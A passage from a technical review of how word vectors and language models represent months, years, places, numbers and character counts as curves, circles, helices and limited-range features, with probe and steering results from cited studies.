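| By half at each step | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1 | 1.22 | 76° |
| Equally for all other sizes | 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 60° |

If the log-ratio falls with the square of the distance, co-occurrence follows a bell curve and the sizes form a straight line. If it falls by an equal amount with each step in distance, co-occurrence follows a double-exponential curve and the sizes form a threshold code with exact right angles. When the same two curves described next-token predictions, they gave a straight line and a new direction for every step, respectively. In the last row, the sizes have no order and form the corners of a simplex.

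Real counts are closest to the third row. Karkada and colleagues found that in English Wikipedia (2.7 billion words), M for months and for years falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them. The symmetry is only approximate, and the world wars break it because so many articles discuss them, but it holds quite well for months. Storan, Tolias and Miolane checked it on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026). The average for each interval accounted for 87% of the variation among pairs of months.

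An exponential falls by nearly equal amounts over short intervals, so neighbouring steps are almost at right angles and the distance between two nearby years grows with the square root of the interval. This conflicts with Modell and colleagues' second hypothesis, in which distance grows in proportion to the interval. With an exact exponential, measuring the curve in finer steps would increase its length without limit. Vectors with few dimensions avoid this because they leave out the finest detail. Both accounts can therefore be approximately right about the same curve at different levels of detail.

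### Waves in the principal components

We can find the shape of the whole curve from its principal components. Each is a list of numbers, one per month, and multiplying the table of M values by this list returns the same list scaled by a constant. Under translation symmetry, each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one place. Shifting a wave only changes where it starts, so multiplying the table by a wave returns a wave of the same frequency. The principal components are therefore sine and cosine waves, and Karkada and colleagues prove that this holds however M falls with distance.

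Let x run from −1 to 1 over the course of a year, and let M fall by a factor of *e* over a distance σ. April is close both to this January and to the next, so they add up the contributions from all such repetitions. With many evenly spaced dates, the coordinates of a date are then proportional to

a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), a₃cos(3πx), …

with aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)) and kₙ = πn.

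For σ = 1, which is half a year, the first three amplitudes are

- a₁ = √(2 / (1 + 9.87)) ≈ 0.43
- a₂ = √(2 / (1 + 39.5)) ≈ 0.22
- a₃ = √(2 / (1 + 88.8)) ≈ 0.15

The sine and cosine of one frequency together trace a circle. The months go around the largest circle once a year, and this circle accounts for 59% of the variation. They go around the next circle twice a year, so January and July coincide on it, and it accounts for 16%. A plot of the first two components therefore shows a plain circle, while a third component adds a ripple that makes the months look like the edge of a saddle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also shows this ripple for months. In Storan and colleagues' word vectors, consecutive months were typically 31 degrees apart on the larger circle and 66 degrees on the smaller one, close to the predicted 30 and 60.

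Years need a different calculation because the scale has two ends. Karkada and colleagues also solve this case exactly for an exponential. The components are still sines and cosines, but the ends determine their frequencies, which are no longer whole multiples of one another. With x running from −1 to 1 over the whole period and σ = 1, the first component is proportional to sin(2.03x), the second to cos(3.29x) minus a constant, and the third to sin(4.91x). The first makes about two-thirds of a wave over this range and the second slightly more than one, so a plot of the two looks like an open loop. Later components add faster ripples, like those researchers have seen in a curve for character counts.

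The first component, the best-fitting straight line, accounts for only 45% of the variation in this example, even though varying a single number generates the whole curve.

Vectors trained on Wikipedia followed the predicted curves for the years 1700 to 2020, with kinks at the world wars. Representations of years in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, had a similar shape. But Gemma processes numbers digit by digit, which also made its representations of years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar to one another.

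The evidence for maps is weaker. Karkada and colleagues assumed that M for two US states falls exponentially with the distance between their centres, and computed the components numerically because states do not form a regular grid. The leading computed components varied slowly across the map, and the components from word vectors, a text-embedding model and Gemma looked similar. But the researchers set the rate of the exponential by eye, and they left out Gemma's first component because it reflected whether a state's name had one token or two.

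The same reasoning applies to the night sky. The counterparts of waves on a sphere are functions called spherical harmonics, which come in groups of three, five, seven and so on. The first group is the three coordinates of a point on the sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the representations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had collected and found the next groups as well, in the predicted order, in five of the seven models, so the sphere is only the first part of a more complicated surface. They also trained word vectors on four astronomy books totalling 131,000 tokens. The positions of the objects in these vectors matched the true sky with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, so even a small amount of text contains a rough map of the sky.

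Symmetrical counts can produce circles even when the things counted are discrete. Storan and colleagues found that the major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales form circles, and their predictions matched the chord vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Yet these chords don't vary continuously, since none lies a third of the way from C major to G major. A circle of weekdays therefore doesn't show that a model represents the time between them.

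### How a probe reads a coordinate from waves

Gurnee and Tegmark's regressions recovered latitudes and dates with high scores, and Karkada and colleagues explain how this can happen on a bent curve. A weighted sum of waves can approximate almost any function of x, including x itself:

x = (2/π)·[sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …].

A linear probe can fit a separate weight to each wave. With only the first wave, it reaches an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61, the same score as for longitudes spread evenly around a circle. Two waves give 0.76, three give 0.83 and ten give 0.94.

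Karkada and colleagues generalize this in their Proposition 4. If slower waves have larger amplitudes, a probe that uses the first r principal components has a squared error of at most a constant times r^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions of the underlying quantity. Halving this bound therefore takes twice as many components for a date, which has one dimension, and four times as many for a position on a map, which has two.

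The proof covers repeating scales, which are the hardest to recover with a linear probe because x jumps from 1 back to −1 while the waves continue smoothly. A scale with two ends is much easier. In the example with σ = 1, the first component alone gives an R² of 0.95, and the first three together give 0.99. So a linear probe could recover dates almost perfectly even from a curve with most of its variation outside the direction the probe uses.

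Karkada and colleagues checked the rule on vectors for the years from 1900 to 2020, using 60 randomly chosen years for training. The training error fell at the predicted rate as they added components. When the number of components reached 60, the probe could fit every training year exactly, and its errors on the other years rose sharply. A penalty on large weights prevented this.

When the training years are chosen at random, this mostly tests interpolation. Predictions beyond the end of the range should be much worse. Suppose M falls by a factor of *e* every 50 years and the vectors reproduce this exactly. Among probes with an intercept that fit the years 1900 to 1979 perfectly, the one with the smallest weights predicts about 1965 for the year 2000. Its estimates start to drift back towards the average just past the training range, whereas with a threshold code they would stay at the last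 training value. This may partly explain why Barenholtz's probes did so badly on whole continents and long periods missing from their training data.

### Circles without the months' own counts

Karkada and colleagues tested whether word vectors simply reproduce the table of counts by setting the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance. They then computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, which would not have happened if the vectors simply reproduced the table, and their inner products closely matched the deleted counts. The researchers left "May" out of the plot because its use as a verb distorts its vector.

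This result depends on the small number of dimensions. Vectors with 25,000 dimensions could reproduce the edited table exactly, including the gap. With 1,000 dimensions they can only capture the strongest patterns in it, and the time of year is a strong pattern because it affects so many words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Co-occurrences with words like these can be enough to place the months on the circle.

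A simple model makes the argument precise. Each word i has a peak season tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)·(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If the time of year is the only thing that connects two words, averaging over t gives a co-occurrence that depends only on the interval between their peak seasons. Translation symmetry then follows from the model and no longer has to be assumed. The strength of each seasonal wave grows with the number of seasonal words, whereas deleting the months' counts changes at most 144 entries in the table. With enough seasonal words, the deletion hardly matters.

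Karkada and colleagues also ran the experiment with tiny vocabularies. The twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months without any counts between months. The words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not help. The error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of seasonal words.

This supports the idea that contrasts such as "snow" against "palm" could jointly encode latitude, but the evidence is direct only for word vectors. Testing the same claim for a language model would require training one without any passages in which two months appear together.

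### Two values give parallelograms, many give curves

In a closely related theory for the two-valued case, *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) describe each word by a list of attributes, such as female/male and royal/not royal, that each take the value +1 or −1. Each attribute multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by its own factor, independently of the others. The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term for each attribute.

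Consider one of these terms, for two words with the values a and b. It can take only three values: one if both words have +1, one if both have −1, and one if they differ. Any three numbers fit the formula

δ + η(a + b) + γab

for some choice of δ, η and γ. The only part that depends on the two words jointly is the product ab, and a single direction is enough to represent it. Each word's vector is then a constant plus a fixed vector for each attribute, multiplied by the attribute's value. Changing "male" to "female" adds the same vector to every word, so "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form an exact parallelogram. This holds however strongly each attribute affects the counts.

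For a continuous quantity, the function C(x − y) usually needs several products, one for each wave, and each product needs its own direction. The two theories agree when the scale has only two values, because centring then leaves one component and the "curve" is a pair of points, which always lie on a straight line.

Both theories use the same kind of word vector and start from the logarithm of the same ratio of probabilities. One makes gender a direction and the other makes the months a circle because they assume different hidden variables, with two values in the first theory and a continuous range in the second. The logarithm can't explain the difference, and if anything it favours straight lines. With plain ratios, Korchinski and colleagues get accurate parallelograms only under restrictive conditions. On a standard set of 19,544 analogies, vectors computed from Wikipedia did better with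 logarithms than without them.

A continuous variable does not guarantee a curve either, since the bell-shaped case in the table gives a straight line. The algebra allows every row in the table, and which row applies depends on how co-occurrence falls with distance in actual text. The log-odds theorems for unordered values do not determine the position of "medium", but here it follows from how often each pair of words appears together.

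Curves and straight attribute directions can also coexist. Karkada and colleagues analyse words that have both a peak season and a list of two-valued attributes. If season and attributes affect co-occurrence independently, their contributions to the log-ratio add, and the seasonal waves are perpendicular to the attribute directions. Changing an attribute then shifts the whole seasonal circle without deforming it. So the parallel differences that Park and colleagues measured between counterfactual pairs are not evidence against curves for other concepts in the same model.

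Both structures survive deletions for similar reasons. Korchinski and colleagues removed the co-occurrences of the word pairs that define an analogy, such as "king" with "queen", and the analogies remained almost as accurate. Their model with 12 attributes also produced good analogies after they randomly removed 85% of the words, which deleted more than 97% of the table. Because they removed the words at random, the result may not extend to threshold codes.

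### Where language models depart from the theory

Even for word vectors, the proofs in their simplest form require that no component of the table has a negative strength. In the real table, from Wikipedia, about half of the components do. Karkada and colleagues extend their proofs to cover this case, but the extension relies on assumptions that are harder to check. In practice, their predictions for the frequencies and relative amplitudes of the waves match well, but the predicted overall size of the curve is usually wrong.

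A language model also changes a word's representation to fit its context. When Gemma 2 2B read the months as single words, "May" was out of place on the circle in every layer. When the prompt began "The month of the year is", the distortion faded from layer to layer. Word counts alone cannot explain this, because the counts for "May" are the same in both cases. Karkada and colleagues say there is still no theory of such effects.

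The unequal steps in GPT-2 are another discrepancy, because they would all be the same length if M depended only on the interval between years. On the logarithmic scale that fitted GPT-2's curve, the steps at the end of the century are almost six times as long as those at the start. This may be because GPT-2 learned from web pages, which may discuss recent years in more detail than Wikipedia does, or because the model's later processing stretches that part of the curve. Comparing GPT-2's curve with the counts in its own training data would help to decide between these explanations, but nobody has done this.

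The shape can depend on the question. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, gave models short texts about three people and dates, each followed by an unfinished sentence. For each proposed shape, they found the projection of the representations that fitted it best, then measured the fit on new examples. When the model had to complete the sentence with who did something first, the dates at the end of the prompt fitted a circle best. When it had to say who was born in a particular season, clusters usually fitted better, although the texts contained the same kind of dates. Lengths of time fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, but the researchers had chosen the lengths on a roughly logarithmic scale. For cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map in all three models tested.

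Several shapes often fitted almost equally well. A representation containing many waves would help explain this, because one projection of the same curve can show a circle and another something close to a line. In that case, the best-fitting shape indicates which projection is cleanest, and the full curve may have more dimensions than any of the proposed shapes.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) offers a different reading, in which the curve is a by-product of separate features with overlapping activations. It analyses text embeddings from Google's Gemini for the 366 possible days of the year, using a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features. Twelve of these features were enough to reproduce the ring formed by the days. Their activations overlap from one part of the year to the next, and plotting only the activations, without the features' directions, still produces the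 ring. The 12 features were picked by inspection, so the result shows that a few separate features can produce a ring, but not that the model is built that way. A set of overlapping features and a sum of waves can describe exactly the same points, so the shape of the curve alone cannot show which description is better.

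## Number size: linear, logarithmic or digit by digit

Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about how language models represent the size of a written number such as 347. Numbers should be an easier case than places or dates, because the text states their values exactly and researchers can generate as many examples as they need. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, used linear probes and concluded that the encoding is linear. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, and Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found that the spacing between represented numbers shrinks as the numbers grow, as on a logarithmic scale. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, concluded that models store each digit separately,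 on its own circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a helix that combines a line with several circles. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, recovered exact numbers from wave-like patterns.

These studies looked at different numbers and measured success in different ways.

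| Study | Models | Numbers | What the researchers fitted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B | 2 to 10 digits | Logarithm of the number, by linear regression | High R², but under 50% of estimates within 1% |
| AlQuabeh and colleagues | Six models, including Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B | 1 to 20, and groups around 100, 1,000 and so on | Spacing along the first principal component | Roughly logarithmic, or more compressed |
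| Cacioli | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | 26 values from 1 to 1,000 | Distances between representations | Log size explains 55–63% of the variation, digit count 8–15% |
| Levy and Geva | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Up to 2,000 | Each digit as a point on a circle | All digits correct for 91% and 92% of numbers |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0 to 99 | A line plus circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | On addition, the fitted helix has 86% of the effect of the original representation |
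| Kadlčík and colleagues | Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models | 0 to 999 | The exact number, from sine and cosine waves | Nearly perfect in most models, poor in OLMo 2 32B |

### Linear in the logarithm

Zhu and colleagues showed that the logarithm of a number's size is linearly decodable, though the word "linear" in their title is easy to misread as referring to the raw values. Their numbers run from 10 to nearly 10 billion, and the largest would dominate a regression on the raw values, so all their probes predict the base-2 logarithm. The output of such a probe rises as much from 10 to 20 as from 1,000 to 2,000. Their finding is compatible with the logarithmic spacing that AlQuabeh and colleagues reported. Cacioli presents the two findings as opposites, mistakenly believing that Zhu and colleagues found a linear target to work better than a logarithmic one.

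Their high R² is also less informative than it looks. They generated 1,000 addition problems for each length from 2 to 10 digits. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly, a probe that recovered only the number of digits would reach an R² of 0.99. In the first layer of Llama-2 7B, the probe seems to recover little else, since its estimates for numbers of equal length barely differ. By layer 10 the estimates follow the true values closely, although fewer than half are within 1%. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe. As with latitude, these results support linear decodability but don't show that the representation curve is straight.

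AlQuabeh and colleagues measured spacing more directly. They took the average position of each group of numbers along the first principal component and compared the length of each step between groups with that of the previous step. The ratio is 10 if position is proportional to the number itself and 1 if it is proportional to the number's logarithm. A ratio below 1 means that the scale is compressed even more than a logarithm. The ratio was 0.54 in Pythia 2.8B, 0.83 in Llama-2 7B, 1.05 in Mistral 7B and 1.33 in the smallest Llama 3.2 model.

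However, the numbers in each group are also about one digit longer than those in the group before, so a model that represented only length would also produce equal steps. AlQuabeh and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with random letter strings of matching lengths. In Pythia, the letters gave nearly the same result as the numbers, with a ratio of 0.53 and a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.94 for numbers. Pythia's compressed scale may therefore have little to do with numerical size. The objection is weaker for Llama-2, where the rank correlation was 0.97 for numbers and only 0.45 for letters.

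The apparent scale also depends on the choice of direction. Replacing the first principal component with a direction fitted to the numbers raised the ratio in every model, including from 1.05 to about 15 in Mistral.

### Logarithmic distances and straight lines

To avoid choosing a direction, Cacioli measured the distance between every pair of representations of 26 numbers, each averaged over five sentences. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, the difference between two numbers' logarithms accounted for 83–88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14–32% for the difference between the numbers themselves.

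Such spacing may come from how often numbers occur. In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli found that the frequency of a number n falls roughly as n to the power −0.77. A theory from neuroscience predicts that a system with limited capacity will space common values further apart, which for frequencies like these gives an approximately logarithmic scale. Cacioli did not train a model on text with different frequencies, so the evidence is only a correlation. The spacing may also follow from the log-odds algebra, in which equal ratios between numbers produce equal steps at the final layer if predictions are bell-shaped in the logarithm.

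Logarithmic distances do not imply a straight path, though. The figure of 83–88% is for cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1, this equals half the squared distance between them. If the squared distance is exactly proportional to the difference in logarithms, then the squared lengths of the steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 40 add up to the squared distance from 10 to 40. By Pythagoras' theorem, the two steps are then at right angles. Taken literally, the fit describes a threshold code on a logarithmic scale. Cacioli also found that logarithms fitted better with ordinary distances. But the main test checked only whether logarithms matched the distances better than the numbers themselves did, both in rank order and in a regression. A threshold code on a logarithmic scale would also pass, although its path turns at every step.

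### How the choice of numbers affects the answer

A logarithm is nearly straight over a short range, so linear and logarithmic scales are hard to distinguish in a study that uses only similar numbers. The table gives the share of the variation in the logarithm that a linear function of the number explains.

| Numbers | Share that a straight line accounts for |
|---|---|
| 100 to 200, spread evenly | 99% |
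| 10 to 99, spread evenly | 93% |
| 1 to 1,000, spread evenly | 77% |
| 1 to 1,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale | 62% |
| Cacioli's 26 values from 1 to 1,000 | 58% |

Even in the first row, where R² is 99%, the spacing is substantially uneven. The natural logarithm rises by 0.095 from 100 to 110 but only by 0.051 from 190 to 200. Measuring individual steps could reveal this, but a researcher who looked only at R² would probably attribute the missing 1% to noise.

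The last three rows cover the same range and differ only in how the numbers were sampled. When numbers are spread evenly from 1 to 1,000, about 90% have three digits, and the small numbers, where the logarithm curves most, have little influence. Of Cacioli's 26 values, 19 are below 100. This is a good choice for distinguishing a linear scale from a logarithmic one, but the result therefore mostly describes small numbers and large ratios.

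The range of numbers tested can't explain the whole dispute. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that after the first layer of GPT-J, an older open model, the first principal component is nearly linear in the number for numbers from 0 to 99. A straight line accounts for only about 80% of the variation in a logarithm from 1 to 99, so a logarithmic scale would have curved visibly. GPT-J's early layers therefore seem to represent numbers on a different scale from the later layers of the models that Cacioli tested.

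### A circle for each digit

The mistakes that models make in arithmetic suggest that they represent numbers digit by digit. When Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers, most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For a sum of 833, an answer such as 823 or 633 was more likely than 834. A model that added up noisy estimates of size would mostly give answers close to the correct sum. Levy and Geva also asked the model which of two numbers was larger when they differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the last digit differed, 97% when the tens digit differed and 92% when the hundreds digit differed, so a larger difference did not make the question easier.

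They then fitted a separate probe for each digit. Each probe maps the representation to a plane in which the digit d lies on a circle at an angle of 36 × d degrees. Combining the digits gave the exact value for over 90% of the numbers not used to fit the probes. A probe that used a single circle with 2,000 positions for the whole value gave the exact number less than 1% of the time.

That comparison is rather lopsided, because neighbouring values on the large circle are only 0.18 degrees apart. More generally, a probe can have a high R² and still rarely recover the exact number. For example, if a linear probe for numbers up to 2,000 has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20, its R² is 0.999, but it gives the exact number only about 2% of the time. Low exact accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a representation of size.

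To test whether Llama 3 uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it problems of the form "x + 0 =" and moved one digit of x to the opposite side of its circle, which should change that digit by 5. The model gave exactly the intended number 10–15% of the time and came close about half the time. A comparable intervention along a linear direction produced the exact number less than 1% of the time. The circles evidently matter, but the modest success rate suggests that the model also represents the number in some other form.

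One of the experiments by Zhu and colleagues also suggests that Mistral 7B computes with individual digits. The model reads 5678 one digit at a time, and a probe at the 7 can recover 567, the value of the digits read so far. The researchers replaced the representation at that position with the one from the same position in 9999. If the model used the value so far, it should have continued as if the number began with 999. Instead, it answered 5678 + 1234 with 6932, which is 5698 + 1234, so only the third digit had changed.

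### Helices and waves

Kantamneni and Tegmark fit a line and circles together. They model the representation of a number a as a fixed matrix multiplied by the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line with a single circle would be a spiral staircase. With several circles, the path turns at several speeds at once while it climbs.

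The circles are useful because a model can add numbers by adding angles. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Adding these angles gives 432 degrees, which is a full turn plus 72 degrees. The number at 72 degrees is 2, the last digit of 12.

The researchers tested the fitted helix by inserting it into GPT-J in place of the actual representation of a number. They measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer in a run that had started with a different number. For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the original representation, the circles alone had 82%, and a polynomial in the number had 37%. The line may add little because the circle with period 100 already distinguishes all the numbers from 0 to 99. For division by 5 with the remainder dropped, the polynomial did as well as the helix, and the leading principal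 components did better than either. The model therefore seems to use different aspects of the same representation for different operations.

Kadlčík and colleagues studied the vectors that a model looks up for number tokens before any layer processes them. Their best probe compares each vector with a pattern of sine and cosine waves for every number from 0 to 999 and picks the closest match. It was more accurate than linear, logarithmic and binary-digit probes, which the researchers took as evidence against a linear encoding. But they scored the probes on whether they recovered the exact number, so the result doesn't rule out a direction that tracks number size. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extended the method to numbers in ordinary sentences and to every layer of six models.

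The exception is OLMo 2 32B, which shows little sign of the waves. It made errors on only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions, so waves are evidently not necessary for accurate arithmetic.

Finding waves also doesn't prove that a model represents digits. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, and also in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. They then trained small models and tested whether a linear classifier could recover a number's last digit from them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 for a transformer. It scored no better than chance for an LSTM, an older type of network, although the LSTM had a stronger wave with period 10. When they replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies,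 the transformer still developed the waves, but its classifier score fell to chance. Number frequencies alone can therefore produce the waves, but whether a classifier can recover the last digit depends on the contexts in which numbers appear.

Whether a digit counts as "linearly" represented depends on the probe. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied the first digit of three-digit sums in Gemma 2 2B. Linear regression on the digit's value failed, but a circular probe and a ten-class linear classifier both reached about 92% accuracy. Arranging the ten digits in a circle explains the difference. A straight line can separate any one point from the other nine, so the classifier works. Regression fails because 9 is next to 0, and even the best weighted sum of the coordinates reaches an R² of only 0.63 for the digit's value.

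### Logarithmic overall, nearly straight locally

A smooth logarithmic scale is nearly straight over short ranges, and Cacioli proposes that this reconciles the linear and logarithmic findings. AlQuabeh and colleagues make a similar argument. But a model's representation of a number also contains its digits, which can matter more than size over short ranges.

Suppose a representation encodes a number's natural logarithm along one axis and its last digit on a circle of radius 0.2. From 40 to 41, the logarithm rises by only 0.025, while the point on the circle moves by 0.124, five times as far. From 40 to 400, the logarithm rises by 2.3 and the point on the circle doesn't move. A researcher would see a logarithmic scale when comparing numbers of very different sizes, but mostly digits when comparing neighbours. A linear probe could recover the logarithm perfectly in both cases. This is almost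 the reverse of the proposed reconciliation, because the path is close to straight on a large scale and turns constantly on a small one.

Cacioli could hardly have detected waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 using these numbers. Sixteen of the 26 values are multiples of 10, where such waves always return to the same point, so the waves add nothing to the distances between those values. Cacioli planned to check for periodic structure only if the smooth scales fitted very badly, which they never did. But a good overall fit can still leave periodic structure in the residuals.

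A smooth logarithmic scale also misses a jump where the number of digits changes. In a follow-up, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) looked at numbers from 70 to 130. In five instruction-tuned models, the highest rank correlation between representational distances and a smooth logarithmic scale was only 0.14 to 0.44. Adding a fixed extra distance for pairs on opposite sides of 100 raised it to between 0.32 and 0.68. A similar boundary at 150 made little difference. Kantamneni and Tegmark also saw a sharp break at 100 in GPT-J. Extra tokens alone don't explain the jump, since Llama 3 also shows it despite having a single token for each of these numbers.

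A more complete description would therefore include log size, separate digits and jumps in length. It would also fit how models judge similarity between numbers. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky et al., 2025) found that these judgements combine logarithmic distance with the number of character edits needed to turn one number into the other.

### One size direction for every kind of text

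A direction that represents log size in one set of prompts may not work in others. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested this with numbers written in two notations, such as 570 and 5.7 × 10². In prompts that asked which of two numbers is larger, a single linear probe for log size reached an R² above 0.998 across both notations in Mistral 7B, and half of its estimates were within 2.3% of the true value. On numbers in scientific papers from arXiv, the best probe reached an R² of only 0.51.

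Some errors on scientific papers must be far larger than the typical one, because slightly noisier estimates alone would not explain the gap. Half of the estimates were still within about 19% of the true value. If the errors followed a bell curve, an R² as low as 0.51 would then require most numbers in the papers to be within a factor of about 1.5 of one another, which is implausible. A single direction seems to give a reasonable estimate for many numbers and a very bad one for others.

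Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers with different roles may occupy different parts of the space. A paper contains years, section numbers and measurements, and the size of a section number rarely matters. They did not try a nonlinear probe on this text, so it is also possible that the model represents the size of some numbers poorly or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

On their controlled prompts, a probe trained on only one notation transferred poorly to the other, with an R² of 0.56 or 0.34 depending on which notation it had learned from. The probe trained on both scored 0.998, which shows that a shared direction exists in one narrow format, but regression won't necessarily find that direction unless the training data require it. The score of 0.51 suggests that no single direction serves all uses of numbers equally well.

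Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) give further evidence for separate uses in *The Representational Geometry of Number*. They put the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences about quantities, order, arithmetic and other topics. In a mathematical version of Qwen2.5, the main directions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. The numbers were still arranged similarly across tasks, and linear maps could largely convert one arrangement into another. Such maps are fairly easy to find with only nine numbers and five sentences per task, so the low overlap is the stronger result.

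*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports interventions on Qwen3-4B as it compared metric lengths. Separately changing the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units steered the model's answers better than changing the overall lengths. When the model compares 5 kilometres with 800 metres, it seems to rely more on two partial comparisons, 5 with 800 and kilometres with metres, than on a single scale of length.

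### Whether "larger" is one direction

The proposed encodings differ in what a size direction could do, either for a probe or as a steering vector.

| Encoding | Can one weighted sum put the numbers in order? | Effect of adding a fixed vector |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in the number | Yes, with equal steps for equal differences | Adds the same amount to every number |
| Straight line in the logarithm | Yes, with equal steps for equal ratios | Multiplies every number by the same factor |
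| Separate circle for each digit | No, because 9 is next to 0 on each circle | Pulls digits towards the same values, whatever the number |
| Helix | Yes, from its straight part | Along the straight part, changes size but leaves the digits as they were |

Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral 7B along a size direction by adding a vector based on their probe to layers 14 to 19, and the model gave a larger answer in 73% of cases. For 2936 + 3519, it gave 12515 instead of 6455. This shows that the direction influences the answer, but the 73% includes any larger answer, so we can't tell from it whether the vector adds to the number, multiplies it or changes its digits.

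A model may also not use its clearest logarithmic scale. Cacioli steered Llama 3 8B along a log-size direction while it compared numbers. At layer 5, the effect was about four times that of a random direction, but at layer 23, where the scale was clearest, it was only 1.2 times. This evidence is weak because many directions in a 4,096-dimensional space fit 26 numbers perfectly, and the later layers may use a different one from the one Cacioli tested.

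Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, offer the most direct test of "larger". They asked Qwen2.5 7B for the maximum of two two-digit numbers. The numbers lay on a curve, yet changing a representation along a single direction was often enough to change the answer. At the second number's position, the model adds together a vector for each number:

x = v₁·f₁(first number) + v₂·f₂(second number),

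where f₁ and f₂ rise with the number but not necessarily in equal steps. The directions v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular, so there is one size direction for each position in the prompt. Neurons in the next layers first compare the numbers within limited ranges and then combine the results into a direction with two values, one for each number being the larger.

This supports a linear encoding of size for comparison. But the two numbers always had different tens digits, so a direction that tracked only the tens digit could have passed the same tests. Pairs such as 42 and 47 would show whether the direction tracks the whole number.

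The result of the comparison doesn't satisfy the log-odds theories' definition of a shared direction, even though it has two values and determines the next token. If the numbers are 60 and 10, "the first is larger" means that "6" should be more likely than "1" as the next token. If they are 10 and 60, the same statement would make "1" more likely than "6". The two differences between unembedding vectors are opposites, so no direction can be a positive multiple of both. The model needs a further step that uses the result to select one of the numbers in the prompt, and the log-odds algebra doesn't describe that step.

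## Character counts and features that cover limited ranges

Source code, old e-mails and many other documents break their lines at a fixed width. To continue such a document, a language model has to predict where the next line break goes. This depends on the number of characters since the last break, which does not appear in the text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces this count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, from the layers that compute it to the prediction that depends on it.

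### Forty-two characters and a long word

In one of their examples, lines have at most 50 characters and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. A space and the word "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the model predicts a line break. When the element is tin instead, the line reaches only 46, and the model writes the word.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks well at every width. A linear probe on the representations after layer 1 recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985.

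The representation curve is far from straight, even though this result looks like excellent evidence for a straight-line encoding. The researchers averaged the layer 2 representations for each count from 1 to 150 and computed the principal components of these averages. The first six components captured 95% of the variation. Along the first three, the averages form something like a helix, and along the next three they twist in a more complicated way.

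The researchers started with one-dimensional regression probes and made little progress. They found the curve only after looking at sparse features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. The crosscoder had a dictionary of 10 million features, ten of which depended strongly and smoothly on the character count. Each of these limited-range features is active only when the count lies within some interval. One covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another 45 to 65. For most counts, two of the features are active, and the intervals widen as the counts grow. The features resemble place cells in animals' brains, each of which is active when the animal is in one part of its surroundings.

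Ten features are enough to rebuild the averages for all 150 counts quite closely. As the count grows, one feature's activation falls while the next one's rises, and the rebuilt curve moves from the first feature's direction towards the second's. The rebuilt curve has slight corners near the feature directions, while the original curve is smooth there.

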